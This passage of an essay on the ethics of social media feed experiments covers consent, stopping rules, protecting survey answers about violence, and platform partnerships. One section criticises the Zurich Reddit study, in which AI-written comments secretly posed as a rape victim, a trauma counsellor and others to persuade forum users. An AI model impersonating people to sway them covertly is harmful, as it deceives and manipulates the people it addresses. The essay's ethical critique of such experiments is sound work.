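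Piccardi and colleagues went further and added hostile posts to some people's feeds on X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* notes that their participants had given informed consent, unlike the users in some experiments by technology companies. The increase was modest and brief, and the posts were already circulating on X. A months-long trial that added material endorsing violence would be much harder to defend, even with consent, because other people would bear part of the risk.

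### What participants agree to, and what they needn't know

Researchers can hide which group someone is in without hiding that there is an experiment. Participants in the trials by Nyhan and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues agreed to take part but didn't know whether their own feed had changed. The University of California, Berkeley's ethics board approved the trial by Stray and colleagues. This secrecy helps to prevent demand effects, and participants who have agreed to either feed lose little by not knowing which one they have.

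It is less clear how much researchers should reveal about their hypothesis. If they warn people that a feed might make them more accepting of violence, the warning could affect their answers. If they mention only "changes to your feed", people can't weigh the risk that matters most. A reasonable compromise is to tell people beforehand that the feed may affect their mood and political opinions, and to explain the exact hypothesis afterwards.

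Researchers should also ask for separate consent for each kind of data they collect. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants for permission to collect the list of accounts they followed and paid them the same whether or not they agreed.

Participants can't consent for their friends. In the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, demoting like-minded sources reduced their views by about 600,000 a day across the whole treatment group, and many of the posts came from friends who had never heard of the trial. Each friend probably lost very little. Privacy is a bigger concern when researchers record the feed, as Stray and colleagues did. They collected 196 million items that participants saw, and other people must have written most of them.

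### Leaving a trial, and stopping one

Participants in the trial by Nyhan and colleagues could leave at any time. They could also withdraw their data until February 2023, when the researchers separated the survey answers from anything that identified people. That was more than two years after the treatment ended.

Leaving a trial doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Someone who turned on X's algorithm and left the trial halfway through would still be following any accounts they had found through the algorithm. Researchers could offer participants a list of the accounts they started following during the trial, so that participants can decide which to keep.

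Nyhan and colleagues also had a stopping rule, a safeguard they borrowed from clinical trials. They would have ended the treatment before the election if it had changed certain measures of individual welfare much more than they expected. Such a rule requires researchers to collect data while the trial is running. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants in October 2020, between the start of the treatment and the election. In the Twitter trial, researchers would have learned of any harm from a survey after three months, too late to prevent it.

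The threshold for stopping a trial should be well above the expected effect because repeated checks produce false alarms. If researchers test a harmless treatment five times at the usual 5% significance threshold, they have about a 14% chance of stopping the trial by mistake. A stopping rule with a high threshold can limit large harms, but it lets smaller ones continue. Even an ordinary significance test could miss a few dozen new supporters of violence in a trial as large as Nyhan and colleagues'.

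### Protecting answers about violence

Someone who tells a researcher that political violence is justified could lose their job or draw police attention if the answer leaked. Researchers can store names separately from answers, link each person's surveys with a random code, and destroy the list matching codes to names after the last survey. They should also find out beforehand whether a court could order them to hand over the data, and tell participants.

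A technique called randomised response protects people even if the data leak. Each participant privately rolls a die before answering. On a 1 they say yes, on a 6 they say no, and on any other number they tell the truth, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere. If p is the share who truly support violence, then:

Share who say yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × p

If 30% say yes, p is 20%. The die adds noise, so researchers in this example would need about three times as many participants to get the same precision as from direct, honest answers.

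Stronger anonymity also makes it harder to act if someone discloses an intention to cause harm. Researchers who promised confidentiality should keep that promise when a participant only expresses an opinion, such as that suicide bombings are sometimes justified. If they reported everyone who held such an opinion, they would name at least 99 people who would never commit violence for each one who would. But if a participant writes that he will attack a particular café on Friday, protecting the people there matters more than keeping his answer confidential.

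Before recruiting anyone, researchers should agree with their ethics committee what counts as a credible threat (for example, a named target, a date or access to a weapon), who will assess it and how quickly, and whom they will contact. The law may limit their choices. In the UK, it is an offence to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that might help to prevent an act of terrorism.

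Participants should learn about this exception to confidentiality before they agree to take part. Some will then be less frank, which makes the survey less accurate, but the alternative is to promise confidentiality that the researchers won't keep. Asking only multiple-choice questions about attitudes makes an accidental disclosure less likely, but doesn't help when researchers also record what people post. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants, far more than a research team could read. A team that collects this much data should decide in advance whether software will search it for threats, and shouldn't imply that anyone is monitoring the posts if that isn't true.

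### Two experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, a change of at most about one word in a thousand. The study didn't measure political attitudes.

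The Facebook users in the experiment didn't know about it. Kramer and colleagues argued that they had consented by accepting the site's data policy when they signed up. Few users could have guessed from a general policy that researchers would try to alter their mood, and none could decline the experiment without leaving Facebook. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

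The second experiment took place on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and didn't tell users. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that the study would not have been feasible if they had told users, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

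In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out when researchers may study people without their consent. They may do so only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must also tell people as soon as possible afterwards and let them remove their data. Hurst adds that research in a community needs permission from those who run it, which in the Reddit case meant the moderators.

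The Reddit experiment fails at least two of these tests. The researchers never asked the moderators, and Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, although she admits she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer. At least part of the question could also have been studied without experimenting on the forum's users. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

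The university's ethics committee had reviewed the experiment, but this didn't prevent the problem. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee had recommended changes but that its decisions were "not legally binding". The researchers also began tailoring replies to guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location without seeking approval for the change, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee now plans stricter reviews and, Swissinfo reports, intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

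Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but their title makes clear that they don't object to experiments as such. Hurst's second test is probably decisive for trials of personalisation. Researchers have changed people's feeds with consent on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit, so they can hardly argue that secrecy is the only way to run such trials.

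Requiring consent limits how far a trial's results apply, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. In AlgorithmWatch's *Social media algorithms are harmless, or are they?*, the media researcher Marco Bastos complains that Meta seems to have allowed the academics to experiment only on volunteers, although it tests its own products on ordinary users. Volunteers can still be divided at random into comparable groups, so Bastos is wrong to say that this violates the requirements for a randomised trial. Companies can change everyone's feed without asking, while academics need permission to compare two feeds. This inconsistency seems a better reason to ask more of companies than to ask less of academics.

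### Who decides which attitudes a feed should encourage?

Stray and colleagues set out to change political attitudes as well as measure them, and they acknowledge that this raises serious ethical and political questions. They answer that they want to make conflict constructive instead of destructive, without eliminating it or enforcing consensus. They draw this aim partly from agonistic democratic theory, which treats disagreement as a permanent and legitimate part of democracy. To assess whether conflict becomes more constructive, they chose existing measures of affective polarisation, empathy between groups and support for political violence.

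This is a good answer for violence, since people of almost any politics can agree that supporters of rival parties shouldn't attack one another. It is weaker for affective polarisation. Someone who believes that the other party threatens her rights may think she is right to feel cold towards it, and established survey questions can't show that she is wrong. Sunstein's example of the antislavery movement shows that a calm society can still be unjust.

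Choosing the rankings also involves judgements. Experts decided which outlets counted as reliable for the ranking that added news. The ranking that favoured posts both parties were expected to value partly avoids this problem, because neither party's taste alone determines the order. But it relied on a language model's estimates of what the average Republican and Democrat would value, and a post that only a small minority cares about would tend to rank low.

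The platforms' own rankings may also affect attitudes, and no voter chose those either, so leaving the feed alone wouldn't avoid the problem. People in a trial have at least agreed to the change and can uninstall the extension. If a platform adopted the trial's ranking for all its users, that consent would no longer apply. The company could restore some of it by explaining the ranking's purpose and letting users turn it off.

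### Working with the platform or without it

Meta paid for the 2020 election project, but the academics took no money from it. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. The researchers also registered their analysis plans before the data were available, which made it harder for anyone to pick a method afterwards to get flattering results.

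Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours in meetings observing the project as its independent rapporteur. Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for future partnerships. "Independence by permission is not independent at all," Wagner wrote in a commentary quoted in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (Times Higher Education, 2023).

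Wagner explained the criticism to Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics invent new kinds of changes to the feed. The academics had no access to users' raw data because they had declined to become temporary employees, so they checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. One team asked for data on who followed whom and was told this wasn't possible. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

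Meta's researchers also influenced which papers came first. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says they expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish them early. An innocent explanation is that these experiments were the quickest to analyse. Either way, the order affected the first headlines, not the estimates. The academics' lack of raw data matters more for the results, because they can't ask about a problem they don't know exists. The later dispute over Facebook's emergency changes shows how much the interpretation of a trial can depend on what the company was doing at the time.

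Researchers who work without a platform avoid these problems and can test rankings that no company has offered to try. However, they have more trouble checking compliance, reaching feeds on phones and keeping participants, and they must find other funders. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says the browser-extension method makes outside audits possible, including by journalists.

Even these researchers depend partly on companies, since X could remove its chronological tab or redesign its site in a way that breaks an extension. Wagner would like laws that protect company researchers who share data and speak openly about how platforms operate. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers obtain platform data, but it doesn't require a company to run an experiment for them.
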